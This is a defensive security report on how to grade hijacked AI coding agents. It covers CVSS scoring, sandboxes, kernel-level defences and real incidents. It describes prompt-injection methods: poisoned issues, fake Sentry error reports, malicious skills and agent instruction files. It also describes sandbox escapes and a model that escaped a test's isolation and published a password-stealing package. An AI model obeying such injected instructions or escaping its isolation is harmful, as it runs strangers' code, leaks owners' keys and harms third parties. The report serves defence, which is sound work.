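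Less than three weeks later, Johann Rehberger, writing as wunderwuzzi (2026), reported in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that he achieved code execution through Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode in 60–80% of his attempts.

These samples are small, as Rehberger says. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* lists three successes in five runs for the main attack, and three in five and four in five for two versions of another. Four successes in five runs are consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 28% and 99%. That doesn't establish an 80% chance that an attack on Claude Code works, though even the low end of the range is well above zero.

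The two results are compatible because Trajectory Labs measured an average over many attacks tuned on an older model, while Rehberger measured attacks he had built for this one. He might have discarded any number of failed attempts first, but that wouldn't matter to a victim.

Willison, who had asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result, later accepted a reader's point that Rehberger's attack isn't a classic prompt injection, because the model never follows a malicious instruction. A test of injected instructions could therefore be accurate and still miss this attack. The distinction is useful for designing defences, but either kind of attack runs a stranger's code on the owner's machine. According to The Next Web's *A researcher hijacked Claude Code*, Anthropic told Rehberger that the behaviour is working as designed.

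### Whether refusals should lower the score

An analyst can account for a model's refusals by rating attack complexity High instead of Low, which lowers the public website agent's score from 9.8 to 8.1 under CVSS 3.1. There is a decent case for this, since an attacker who expects hundreds of failures can't rely on the attack, and somebody might notice any one of them. It also seems wrong to give an agent that resists more than 99% of attacks the same score as one that follows instructions in every README. Companies would get no credit for progress, and customers couldn't tell the two agents apart by their scores.

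Severity ratings, however, are meant to cover a capable attacker who knows the product and can retry at little cost. Hofer and colleagues make the same assumption in their tests, following an old principle of cryptography that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows how it works. The 6,000 emails cost the assistant's owner about $500 in model fees, or roughly eight cents each, and must have cost the senders almost nothing. Conventional software also has flaws that depend on luck. In a race condition, an attack works only if two operations coincide, so attackers repeat it until they do.

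The second argument seems stronger for an agent that anyone can reach. A vulnerability score is supposed to describe a successful attack, and the low rates mostly reflect failed attempts. The rates also depend more on the model than on the product around it. In Anthropic's browser test, replacing Sonnet 5 with Mythos 5 would have raised the rate from 0.93% to 29.7%, even with the rest of the agent unchanged. A score based on the lower rate would be out of date as soon as a user switched models.

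An analyst could more easily defend a High complexity rating if an adaptive attacker had made many attempts to run a command through the exact product and had still broken very few scenarios. Fable 5's coding test comes fairly close, but its 0.41% is a success rate per attempt, and the analyst would need to know how many scenarios were broken at least once. Even with that rating, the website agent's score would drop by less than two points, from Critical to High severity, because an attacker can do as much with a shell gained on the 200th attempt as with one gained on the first.

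Success rates are more useful for judging how likely a break-in is, provided that the number of attempts an attacker will get is also known. If an agent sorts every issue filed on a public project, strangers can try as often as they like. A developer who asks an agent to summarise one library gives the library's author a single attempt, so a success rate of 0.41% means a chance of about 1 in 240, assuming the author hasn't tested the attack beforehand.

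## How far isolation limits the damage

When an injection succeeds, the damage depends on what the agent's environment allows the attacker's command to do. A sandbox can sometimes limit the damage enough that a hijacking isn't a severe breach. But many sandboxes leave the agent with keys and a way to send data out, which is most of what an attacker wants.

Trail of Bits, whose auditors got past the approval steps of three agents, recommends sandboxing as the primary control. A sandbox applies the same limits to any command, whereas a filter has to detect every dangerous use of every permitted command, and common commands have hundreds of options between them. The recommendation is based on the auditors' experience, and they didn't measure how much damage sandboxes prevent.

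### What a sandbox restricts

A sandbox can limit which credentials (passwords, keys and tokens) a program can use, as well as its access to files, networks and processes. File and network limits depend on each other. According to Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts*, an agent with unrestricted network access could send out a developer's keys, and an agent that can change any file could escape the sandbox and gain network access.

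Claude Code has a built-in sandbox that users can turn on. According to Anthropic's *Sandboxing*, a sandboxed command can write only inside the project folder and connect only to approved domains, and any program it starts inherits both limits. By default, the command can still read most files on the computer, which may include files where other programs keep their keys. Unless the user blocks those files, only the network limit stops an attacker from stealing their contents.

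The sandbox also has gaps by design. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* says the sandbox covers shell commands but not MCP servers, so a hostile server like the one in TrustFall would run outside it. If a command fails because of the sandbox, the model can request permission to run the command outside it, which brings back the approval prompt. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it.

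Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use. This is more convenient, and perhaps also more secure if people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

### Kinds of sandbox

The main kinds of isolation differ in how much they share with the host, the computer they run on. The kernel matters most. It is the core of an operating system and handles every program's requests, known as system calls, to open a file, start a process or make a connection. The table draws on Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents*.

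| Kind | How it works | What an attacker has to defeat to get out | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating-system rules | The host's kernel refuses requests that the rules don't permit | The rules or the host's kernel | Very little slowdown |
| Container | The program gets its own files, processes and network but uses the host's kernel | The container's settings or the host's kernel | Little slowdown, more setup |
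| Container with gVisor | A separate program handles most system calls before they reach the host's kernel | gVisor first, then the host's kernel | Almost none for pure calculation, but opening and closing many files can be 10 to 200 times slower |
| Virtual machine | A complete operating system runs with its own kernel | The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines | High, though the lightest kind starts in under an eighth of a second |
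| Remote session | The agent works in a virtual machine on the vendor's computers | The same, and an escape leads to the vendor's machine instead of the user's | The project's code has to leave the user's computer |

A sandbox's contents depend little on its type. If a developer attaches a whole home folder to a virtual machine, an attacker in that machine can read the folder even if the hypervisor is the strongest available.

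Strong isolation can also make a product less reliable and hide a hijacked agent from a company's security team. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, originally ran entirely inside a virtual machine. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* recounts that any failure while the machine was starting made the product unusable, so the company moved the agent loop outside and kept only code execution inside. Companies' security teams also complained that their software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic lets them retrieve event logs afterwards, but concedes that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

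### One hijacked agent in three settings

Suppose the same injection leads the same agent to run an attacker's program on a developer's laptop, on an automated build server that holds deployment keys, and on a disposable machine with no secrets and no network. In the last case, the harness runs outside the disposable machine and passes commands in, because an agent with no connection couldn't reach its model.

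| | Developer's laptop | Build server | Disposable machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files | Everything the developer's account can read | The project and its build tools | A copy of the project |
| Keys | Saved keys, tokens and browser sessions | Keys for publishing the software | None |
| Network | The internet and the company's internal network | Usually the internet | None |
| After the job | The program can stay for months | The server may be gone, but the keys still work | Nothing remains |
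| Worst likely result | Access to every system the developer uses | A tampered release for every customer | A false or booby-trapped result |
| CVSS 3.1 impacts | All High | All High | None, or integrity Low |
| CVSS 3.1 score | 9.8 | 9.8 | 0 or 5.3 |

To keep the comparison to the impacts, the scores assume a network attack that needs no click.

A developer's laptop gives an attacker the widest variety of targets. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026), in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes*, note that source code, cloud tokens, browser sessions and the right to publish packages are often close together there. Some keys are exposed even if the agent never opens a file. Apache Magpie's *Secure agent setup* explains that developers often have their shell load keys at startup for other tools, and every command the agent launches inherits them.

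A build server may hold much less than the laptop, but the attacker needs only the publishing keys, and deleting the server after the job doesn't revoke them. In Utevsky's test, a hostile project sent out a pipeline's secrets within seconds. CVSS gives the laptop and the server the same score because all three impacts are at their maximum for both, even though a tampered release from the server could harm far more people.

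The attacker's program still runs on the disposable machine, so the attack is technically remote code execution, but the attacker gets very little from it. The program can't connect back, so the attacker has to decide in advance what it will do and can't look around or receive anything. The program can waste some computing time and tamper with the agent's result. If the agent was only answering a question, the user gets a wrong answer. If it was writing code, the attacker's changes could leave the machine in the finished code and run wherever somebody uses it next. The score of 0 is therefore fair only if somebody checks the agent's work before using it.

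Most real sandboxes fall between these extremes. A container might hold one project and a token that can read a small test database. If an analyst lowers all three impacts from High to Low, each value drops from 0.56 to 0.22, and the 9.8 becomes 7.3:

```
Combined impact = 1 − 0.78 × 0.78 × 0.78 = 0.525
Impact          = 6.42 × 0.525           = 3.37
Exploitability  = 3.89 (unchanged)
Score           = 3.37 + 3.89            = 7.26, rounded up to 7.3
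```

The 7.3 score is still High. More than half of it now comes from how easy the attack is, which a sandbox does not change. The 7.3 is an environmental score, so it applies only to that one installation.

### Keys and network access

In February 2026 a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's staff with a phishing email that asked a colleague to run a prompt in Claude Code, and the colleague ran it. The prompt read like routine setup instructions, but one step had the agent read a file of Amazon cloud keys and send the contents to an outside address. Anthropic ran the prompt 25 times, and the agent sent the keys in 24 of those runs.

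The user had typed the request, so safeguards that compare an agent's actions with the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have prevented the leak, either a sandbox that kept the key file out of reach or a network rule that blocked the outgoing request. The type of sandbox would hardly have mattered, because a virtual machine with the key file inside and an open network would have leaked the keys just as the laptop did.

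Keys matter because they work from anywhere. An attacker who has copied one no longer needs the agent or the machine, and deleting the sandbox doesn't revoke the key. Network access matters because it lets the attacker collect what the agent can read and send new instructions.

A list of approved domains helps less than it appears to. Claude Cowork's list included Anthropic's own servers because the product doesn't work without them. An outside researcher put a file in the user's workspace that contained hidden instructions and a key to the researcher's own Anthropic account. Cowork followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The network check allowed the upload because the destination was on the list. Anthropic now regards each approved domain as permission to use every function available there. It fixed this case by adding a second check that accepts only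 requests carrying the session's own token.

The approved-domain check also normally relies on the name a program gives for its destination and does not look inside the encrypted traffic, so hostile code may be able to reach an unapproved server through an approved one. Companies can close this gap with a proxy (a program that relays network traffic) that decrypts and inspects everything, but they then have to manage the certificates this requires.

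It is safest to keep keys out of the sandbox entirely. Anthropic recommends that the agent send its requests without credentials to a proxy outside the sandbox, which adds the key and forwards them. A hijacked agent can then use the key while the session lasts but can't copy it. The proxy can also refuse particular actions. In Anthropic's cloud sessions, for example, the GitHub proxy rejects requests to delete a branch. But if the proxy adds a powerful key to every request, an attacker can do nearly as much as with the key itself, at least until somebody ends the session. PocketOS could have lost its database through such a proxy too.

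### Getting out of the sandbox

Two flaws in Claude Code's sandbox became public early in 2026. In both, code inside the sandbox wrote something that a part of Claude Code outside the sandbox then acted on.

NVD's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes a settings file that Claude Code's sandbox protected only if the file already existed. Code inside the sandbox could create the missing file, and the next time Claude Code started, it would carry out the file's instructions with the user's full rights. NVD's *CVE-2026-39861* describes a flaw that let a sandboxed command and the program outside the sandbox together write beyond the project folder without asking, which neither could do alone. Anthropic fixed the first flaw in version 2.1.2 and the second in version 2.1.64, and users with automatic updates have both fixes.

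| Flaw | CVSS 3.1 | CVSS 4.0 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-25725 | 10.0 | 7.7 |
| CVE-2026-39861 | 10.0 | 7.7 |

Aqua Security's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) and OSV's *GHSA-vp62-r36r-9xqp* (2026) list the CVSS 3.1 scores, whose vectors record a changed scope and no user interaction. The CVSS 4.0 vectors record that the attack has a precondition and requires passive user interaction, and that it harms no system beyond the vulnerable one. The lack of further harm seems odd, because the flaw's whole effect is to let code out of a sandbox. The scorer may have counted the sandbox and the developer's computer as one system.

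Cohen and colleagues at the security company Pillar published seven findings in July 2026 on Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Google's Antigravity. They report that the agent almost never had to break its sandbox. Instead, it wrote a file it was allowed to write, and a trusted program outside the sandbox later ran the file or took settings from it. The download flaw in Semantic Kernel, CVE-2026-25592, worked in much the same way.

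They trace the failures to four habits of design:

- Some sandboxes allow everything except a list of forbidden operations, and the list is never complete.
- Project settings can start programs outside the sandbox, and the agent is allowed to edit them.
- Some agents approve commands by name, although the same command can be harmless or dangerous depending on its options.
- Powerful background services on the same computer will take requests from inside the sandbox and carry them out without its limits.

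After finding a similar weakness involving a background service in a development version of one of its own agent tools, Microsoft advised developers to require a login for such services, even if only programs on the same machine can reach them. It also recommends running a web-browsing agent under a different user account from the developer's, or in a container or virtual machine.

Pillar sells software that monitors developers' machines for this kind of handover, so it has an interest in making sandboxes look weak. But the companies' responses support the findings. Cursor fixed its flaws, and OpenAI paid a bounty for a high-severity bug. Google accepted the two Antigravity reports as valid but downgraded them as hard to exploit. These companies evidently treat the sandbox as a security boundary, and don't argue that the user permitted whatever crossed it. GitLab's *CVE-2026-55607* (2026)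 describes another escape in the same month, from Claude Code.

Sandboxes are still useful because an attacker who hijacks the agent needs a second flaw to escape, and the vendor can fix that flaw permanently. Anthropic reports that the hypervisors and gVisor in its products have been dependable, and that the failures came from the newer software it had built around them. But the escapes show that a company can't assume a sandbox is intact just because it is switched on, especially if the agent's files go back to a machine where other programs will act on them.

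### Enforcement in the kernel

An ordinary sandbox has fixed rules, which are either too loose for some tasks or too tight for others. Several systems from 2026 try to fit the limits to the task and enforce them in the kernel. The agent's commands can't avoid limits enforced there, because even a thoroughly deceived agent needs a system call to open a file or make a connection.

Someone or something has to decide what each task requires. In *ContractWarden* (2026), a person authorises a set of limits, but could be as inattentive as with other approvals. *ActPlane* (2026) compiles rules for a project or task into operating-system policy. In tests on 361 safety tasks, it prevented 74% of the unsafe behaviour that occurred without it and slowed the work by 1.9% to 8.4%.

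*Kernel-Layer Runtime Defense for LLM Agents Against Indirect Prompt Injection* (Kashyap, Shivakumar and colleagues, 2026) describes Argus, which derives the limits from the user's request. If the user asks the agent to fix a failing test in one folder, Argus permits changes in that folder and connections to a short list of routine sites. It pauses any other change or connection before it takes effect. Simple rules settle the clear cases, and a separate language model judges the rest. If an action is rejected, Argus stops only the offending command, so the agent can try another way. Once a program has read a secret, such as a key file, it can't send data even to a routine site without a further check.

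The researchers tested Argus with an agent that ran real shell commands, in 126 attack scenarios and 43 harmless ones. They ran each scenario five times and counted an attack as successful if it worked even once.

| Model | Attacks that worked without Argus | Attacks that worked with Argus | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 97.3% | 38.9% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55.9% | 27.9% | 4.7% |
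| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.1% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 56.8% | 36.9% | 27.9% |

The agents' task completion rate fell by only 0.7 percentage points on average. The false alarms on GLM-5.2 are more worrying. Argus flagged 12 of the 43 harmless tasks, and although the agent usually recovered, a security team would have had to investigate all 12 alerts.

Argus did best against the attacks closest to ordinary remote code execution. When the attacker wanted a command to run, no attack succeeded against three of the four models. Argus did much worse when the attack looked like normal work, such as reading a file or requesting a web page. In those groups, between 20% and 47% of attacks failed against every model except Opus 4.7, which refused nearly all of them by itself. No attack switched Argus off, including those designed to.

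With GPT-5.1, nearly four in ten attacks still succeeded, so an analyst couldn't lower the impact ratings because of Argus alone. Removing the network blocks every upload, whereas Argus leaves the network on and has to work out which uploads the user would want. For the hard cases, it relies on another model's judgement.

### Keeping untrusted text away from tools

A different approach is to keep untrusted text from ever reaching the part of the agent that can run commands. Claude Code does a mild form of this by using a separate model call to read web pages. Anthropic describes a stricter version, in which a sub-agent (a helper agent with its own prompt) reads the untrusted content and returns structured facts instead of text.

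For the PyCronos issue, a sub-agent without tools might fill in a form with three facts: the report concerns Windows, the problem is a crash, and the affected version is 2.1. The attacker could make any of these false, but could not pass on a command as long as the form had no field that could hold one. Adding a field for free-form notes would let the attacker pass on commands again. Anthropic also warns against trusting the sub-agent's report more than the original page just because the report comes from inside the system.

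CaMeL, an earlier research design, keeps the same separation for a whole task. The agent must write its steps as a structured plan, which a special interpreter carries out. The interpreter records where each piece of data came from and checks this against a policy before every tool call. Text from an issue could change a summary, but it shouldn't be able to add a step that runs a program.

Kashyap and colleagues compared CaMeL with Argus and three simpler defences, all on GPT-5.1, the easiest of their models to attack.

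| Defence | Attacks stopped | False alarms | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.7% | n/a | 98.4% |
| Marking untrusted text | 2.7% | 0% | 100% |
| Telling the model to ignore instructions in it | 3.6% | 0% | 100% |
| A classifier that screens documents | 22.2% | 20.9% | 100% |
| CaMeL | 54.8% | 4.7% | 77.0% |
| Argus | 61.1% | 0% | 98.2% |

CaMeL stopped far more attacks than the three simpler defences, but it reduced the agent's usefulness by about a fifth. Developers also have to rebuild the agent's control program to use it. Argus's developers ran the comparison on their own benchmark, which may not suit CaMeL. Some of the attacks were in the user's request itself, so there was no untrusted source to separate. This kind of control also works poorly for a shell, because one permitted command can do many things that the interpreter doesn't track.

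Separating the agent from outside text interferes least with its work when it needs only a few facts from that text. An agent that sorts bug reports by product and urgency could work entirely from a form. An agent that has to reproduce a bug can't do its job without the steps a stranger wrote, including any commands. Its owner can still have it run those commands on a machine with no keys and no network.

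## Attacks on real systems and how incidents are graded

A severity score measures what an attacker could do, and nearly every attack described so far was a researcher's demonstration. Real attacks have done serious damage, but manipulated models caused only part of it. In the largest theft documented here, the malware was already running before any model was involved. In the best-documented case where outsiders probably hijacked an agent, the attacker gained the ability to send any program to a coding tool's users but made almost no use of it.

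### A bug report and a stolen publishing key

Cline is an open-source coding agent with about five million installs. On 21 December 2025 its developers set up Claude to sort issues filed on the project's GitHub page. Anyone with a GitHub account could start this agent by filing an issue, and the agent could run shell commands.

In *Clinejection* (adnanthekhan, 2026), security researcher Adnan Khan tested Cline's setup on a copy of the project. He put an instruction in an issue's title, and the agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, carried it out in every test. The agent's job had no permission to change the project's code and held no publishing keys. But it shared a cache, a store of files that automated jobs reuse to save time, with the job that published a new version each night. An attacker could plant altered files in the cache, wait for the nightly job to load them, and copy that job's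 publishing keys, which also worked for Cline's main releases.

Khan reported this on 1 January 2026 and tried several more times to reach the company. Cline acted only after he published his findings on 9 February, removing the agent within 30 minutes and starting to replace its keys. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), someone deleted the wrong npm registry key and left the exposed one active. On 17 February an intruder used that key to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool.

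The intruder changed only the installation script, so that it also installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent. Cline replaced the altered version after about eight hours. The security company StepSecurity estimated that it was downloaded roughly 4,000 times, according to Briefly's *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems* (2026). Microsoft noticed a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day.

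Cline found no sign of stolen user data and called the impact low, which fairly describes what happened. But the impact was low because of what the intruder chose to do, and the intruder could have used the same key to send a password stealer to the same machines.

The attacker probably got in through the agent, though nobody has proved it. Khan found signs that someone had tampered with the cache between 31 January and 3 February, and considers the issue-sorting agent the most obvious route. On 10 February an anonymous person emailed him claiming to hold working Cline keys. Cline also blames the injection flaw, but neither account identifies the issue that contained the injected instruction.

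Cline, which had to clean up after a breach, concluded that giving a model a shell in a job that reads strangers' text is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". That is the argument for treating a hijacked agent as remote code execution.

### Malware that used AI tools

The August 2025 attack on Nx, a popular tool for building software, also began with a title written by a stranger, but it didn't require a model to read the title. One of the project's automated jobs had a conventional injection flaw that was only a few days old. According to BeyondMachines (2025), the attacker exploited it with a specially written pull request title and stole Nx's npm publishing key.

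On 26 August the attacker published malicious versions of the main Nx package, which had more than 3.5 million weekly downloads according to The Hacker News (2025). When a developer installed one, a script collected GitHub and npm tokens, login keys for other machines, and cryptocurrency wallets. It then posted them in a new public repository under the developer's GitHub account.

The script also looked for AI tools on the machine. Socket's *Nx npm Packages Compromised in Supply Chain Attack Weaponizing AI CLI Tools* describes how the script used the command-line versions of Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q to search the disk for sensitive files. StepSecurity (2025) called the script the first known malware to do this.

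According to BeyondMachines, the security company Wiz counted more than 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 files among the leaked data. Two days after the first attack, researchers warned that attackers were already using the leaked credentials in a second wave of attacks.

The Nx attack is the strongest evidence here of serious harm, but it is weak evidence about hijacked agents, because the attacker's script was already running with the developer's rights before it called a model and could have searched the disk without one. Removing the AI tools would only have made the search less convenient. In Cline's case, removing the issue-sorting agent in time would have blocked the attacker's probable way in.

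An attack on Amazon a month earlier used a similar plan and failed. The attacker obtained a GitHub token from the build configuration of Amazon Q's VS Code extension. The token had more rights than it needed, and the attacker used it to add code to the extension. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) confirms that Amazon shipped the code to users in version 1.84.0. The code was meant to call Amazon Q's command-line agent, but a syntax error stopped it, so it changed nothing on customers' systems.

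INCIBE's *CVE-2025-8217* (2025) lists the Amazon flaw at 4.0 and INCIBE's *CVE-2025-10894* (2025) lists the Nx compromise at 9.6, though in both cases an outsider got code into an official release. Much of the difference probably comes from the Amazon attacker's typing mistake, so the scores partly reflect what happened as well as what the access allowed.

### Instructions from the software's own author

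The legitimate maintainer of jqwik, a testing library for Java, planted an instruction for AI agents in version 1.10.0, released on 25 May 2026. During test runs, the library prints a line telling agents to delete the project's jqwik tests and code. *protestware for coding agents* (2026) explains that the library then prints control characters that erase the line from a terminal. A person watching the tests doesn't see the instruction, but an agent that captures the output receives all of it.

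The maintainer considers generative AI unethical, and the release notes strongly discouraged using the new version with coding agents. He called the line "openly communicated resistance". A user found it two days after the release, while checking an automatic update.

Snyk's *Protestware by open source maintainer to hinder agentic coding* (2026) points out that nobody stole a password or exploited a flaw, so checks on who published the package would have found nothing wrong. Scanners also tend to look for suspicious behaviour, such as network connections or file changes, and this code only prints a short English sentence.

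The AI Now Institute reports that Claude Code detected and stopped the instruction, but other agents did not. Published accounts mention users abandoning the library but no confirmed loss of code. This was an attempted hijacking, because an agent that obeyed would have let an outsider choose an action on its owner's machine. The damage would probably have been small, since the maintainer asked for a single deletion and most projects keep a history from which developers can restore deleted files.

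### Tenet's test on other companies' agents

Tenet Security, a start-up that sells protection for agents, showed in June 2026 that the PyCronos attack also works outside a laboratory. The demonstration used Sentry, a service that collects error reports from running software. Websites send these reports using a key that is visible in their public code, so anyone can copy the key and submit a false report. Sentry documents this visibility as safe because the key can submit reports but not read them.

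Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes sending false reports containing instructions formatted like Sentry's own repair advice. When a developer asked an agent to deal with the latest errors, the agent fetched the report through Sentry's MCP server, treated the advice as genuine and installed the package it named. Tenet calls the technique Agentjacking.

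More than 100 agents acted on the fake error reports. They belonged to more than 100 companies, including one of the hundred largest in the United States, according to SC Media's *Agentjacking attack exploits AI coding tools with fake error reports* (2026). The package was Tenet's own test program, according to Hackread's *Agentjacking* (2026), so these companies' systems ran a stranger's code, but no attacker stole anything.

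Tenet's other headline figure, 2,388 exposed organisations, is much weaker evidence. It counts organisations whose Sentry keys the researchers found. Many of them may never have connected an agent to Sentry, so the 100 successes don't imply a 4% success rate.

Tenet reported the problem to Sentry on 3 June, and Sentry added a content filter. CPO Magazine said it was unclear whether criminals had used the technique. Tenet has an interest in alarming its customers, but more than 100 agents ran an outsider's package, so attackers could already have done this to working companies by the middle of 2026.

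### Attacks reported in autumn 2026

In October, a security company stopped an agent that was about to install malware. According to Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, someone had started the agent in a customer's Downloads folder, which contained an instruction file called AGENTS.md. Coding agents take directions from such files, as Claude Code does from CLAUDE.md, and this one contained an instruction to install `function-color`, a known malicious npm package.

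Forever Security says it blocked the agent before any of the package's code ran. David (2026), in *AGENTS.md in Downloads*, notes that the company couldn't determine how the file got into the Downloads folder. Forever Security argues that a website can save such a file without the visitor clicking anything, and in its tests, similar files hijacked both Codex and Claude Code. An automatic download is plausible in the customer's case but has not been established. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) points out that Forever Security sells monitoring for agents and is the only source for the details.

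In September, Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, reported a far more damaging break-in, summarised in *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026). An attacker took over a coding assistant's active session at a company that sells online software, and the assistant recommended a malicious Python package. Once installed, the package stole GitHub tokens, stored secrets and source code. The attacker then released a worm, a self-copying program, which spread through about 100 of the company's internal repositories. The attacker also poisoned one of the company's packages, which caused a second infection.

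This is the closest case to a hijacked agent causing a major breach, but Trent doesn't explain how the attacker took over the session. If the attacker injected text that the assistant read, a manipulated model caused the breach. If they instead stole the developer's login and typed the requests themselves, it was account theft, with the assistant used as a tool.

Criminals have also put their instructions in skills for agents. Trent describes a campaign called ClawHavoc, in which attackers placed many malicious skills on a marketplace. They relied on agents following the skills' written instructions to download and run a program that stole browser passwords, login keys and wallets. A separate analysis of nearly 100,000 skills confirmed 157 as malicious, or about one in 600, and one attacker was responsible for more than half of those. At that rate, the risk from any single skill is low, but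 it adds up for someone who installs dozens.

An agent can also run code on strangers' machines without an attacker. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had reached the real internet during a security test after the test's isolation failed. According to Trent, the model believed it was still in a simulation and published a password-stealing package on PyPI. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package within about an hour, which for their owners was remote code execution.

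### Break-ins that need no manipulated model

Attackers also exploit ordinary flaws in the software that companies use to build agents. For example, CVE-2025-3248, a flaw in the web-based agent builder Langflow, allowed anyone who could reach the server to run Python code without logging in. The attacker sent the code directly to the server, so the attack didn't depend on a model reading anything. CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities in May 2025. Such cases show that agent software attracts attackers, but the flaws would be just as serious in software unrelated to AI.

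Attackers look for these flaws soon after disclosure. SecureW2's *The May 2026 AI Agent Framework RCE Wave* (2026) reports that a scanner probed for a flaw in PraisonAI, another agent framework, 3 hours and 44 minutes after the flaw was disclosed. The scanner had reached a honeypot, a decoy that security researchers set up to record attacks, so the probe doesn't show that the attacker found a victim, though SecureW2 counts it as exploitation in under four hours.

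Other reports concern attackers who use AI as their own tool. SmarterArticles' *Your AI Agent Will Be Compromised* (2026) cites a report by the security company Check Point, which describes AI doing hands-on work during live break-ins. In less than a week, one developer used AI to write an 88,000-line program for controlling hacked machines. The victims of such attacks may not use agents at all, so these cases have no bearing on how to rate a hijacked agent.

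Check Point's figures on prompt injection are more relevant. Its detections of indirect injection rose about fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of the prompts it observed. A detection could be a researcher's test, a false alarm or an attack that the model ignored. The figures therefore suggest that attempts are increasing, but they don't show how many succeeded.

In June 2026, Microsoft's researchers described AutoJack, a severe flaw in AutoGen Studio, a Microsoft prototype for building agents. The flaw has no known victims. A background service on the developer's machine would start any program named in a connection request. It accepted requests only from the same machine, to keep out hostile websites. But it had no login check, because the developers had left that check to a part of the program that never performed it.

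An attacker could get around the restriction through a browsing agent on that machine. When the agent opened the attacker's web page, the page's code ran in the agent's browser and could connect to the service from inside the machine. In the demonstration, a user asked the agent to summarise a page, and opening it was enough to start the attacker's chosen program on the desktop.

Microsoft fixed the code before including it in any packaged release. Its researchers inspected the published package and confirmed that it didn't contain the vulnerable service. The flaws exposed only developers who had built the program from unfinished source code during a limited period. An analyst could justify a high severity score for the chain of flaws, but there was no incident to grade.

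### Grading what happened

The OECD's monitor of AI events distinguishes incidents, which harmed somebody, from hazards, which could have. The monitor's entry on Tenet's product launch, *Tenet Security Launches to Prevent Malicious AI Agent Actions in Enterprises* (2026), identifies no harm that had occurred. AutoJack would also be a hazard by that distinction.

Security teams need finer grades after an incident. NIST's 2012 incident-handling guide, since replaced, graded incidents by how much they disrupted an organisation's work, what information the organisation lost and how hard recovery would be. A team investigating a hijacked agent can use much the same criteria, and also check how many systems the attacker reached and whether any access remains.

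| Incident | Systems reached | Data exposed | What remained | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx | Machines that installed the malicious versions | Over 1,000 valid GitHub tokens and about 20,000 files | Stolen keys, which attackers soon used again | Replace every exposed key and take down the public copies |
| Software company, September 2026 | About 100 repositories | Tokens, secrets and source code | A worm and a poisoned package | Replace the keys and clean every repository |
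| Cline | Roughly 4,000 downloads | No known loss of user data | OpenClaw, until the user removed it | Update, uninstall OpenClaw and replace the publishing key |
| Amazon Q | Installations of version 1.84.0 | None | Code that couldn't run | Update the extension |
| Downloads folder | One computer | None, because the agent was stopped | The instruction file | Delete the file and find out how it arrived |

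By these measures, the first two were serious breaches and the last three did little harm. Whether an attacker manipulated a model doesn't determine the grade. Nx was worse than Cline because its attacker stole credentials, which Cline's attacker didn't try to do.

An incident's first grade can also be wrong. On 11 February Cline told Khan that it had replaced all its publishing keys, that nobody had published an unauthorised release and that users didn't need to do anything. Six days later the intruder used the key that Cline had missed. A team should therefore keep the grade provisional until it has confirmed that every stolen key has stopped working.

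### Responding to a suspected hijacking

Microsoft's advice to treat the whole machine as compromised applies to hijacked agents in general, not just those built with Semantic Kernel. Once an attacker has run a command, removing the agent or its prompt doesn't remove anything the command installed.

For a flaw like Semantic Kernel's, the exposure window that Microsoft tells users to search ends when they upgrade to a fixed version. A flaw in an agent's setup has no fixed version, so the window ends only when someone removes the agent's access and replaces the exposed keys. Cline reviewed the releases it made over 58 days, from 21 December, when it installed the issue-sorting agent, to 17 February, when it revoked the last key.

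The automatic searches that Microsoft published for Semantic Kernel cover only the previous 30 days. A team with a longer window to check, as in Cline's case, would have to extend the searches and would need to have kept the older records.

Some of the evidence is outside the machine's own process, file and network records. OSV's *Malicious code in nx (npm)* (2025) tells Nx users to search their GitHub security logs for a repository with "s1ngularity-repository" in its name, because the malware created it under their accounts. Cline compared its published packages, file by file, with the source code they should have come from. Such a check can reveal a tampered release even if the attacker left no trace on a developer's machine.

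The team should replace every credential the agent could reach, even without proof that an attacker took it, and investigate which other systems the machine could connect to. Cline had believed its npm key was gone because npm's management page showed no active keys. It now tests whether the old credential has stopped working.

### Who has to be told

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers to report certain security problems in their products from 11 September 2026. It covers most software sold in the EU, including products already on the market. Open-source software that nobody supplies commercially is largely exempt, so a volunteer's testing library is probably exempt.

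A manufacturer must report any vulnerability that it learns attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe incident that affects the product's security. It must send an early warning within 24 hours of finding out and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available for an exploited vulnerability, or within a month of the fuller notification for a severe incident. The reports go to a national response team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The manufacturer must also inform affected users.

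An incident counts as severe if it has led, or could lead, to malicious code getting into the product or running on a user's systems. A theft like the one at Cline would probably qualify today because the intruder, who installed a harmless program, could have used the stolen key to deliver a harmful one. Tenet's test would be less likely to count as active exploitation, because the Act uses that term only for exploitation by malicious actors.

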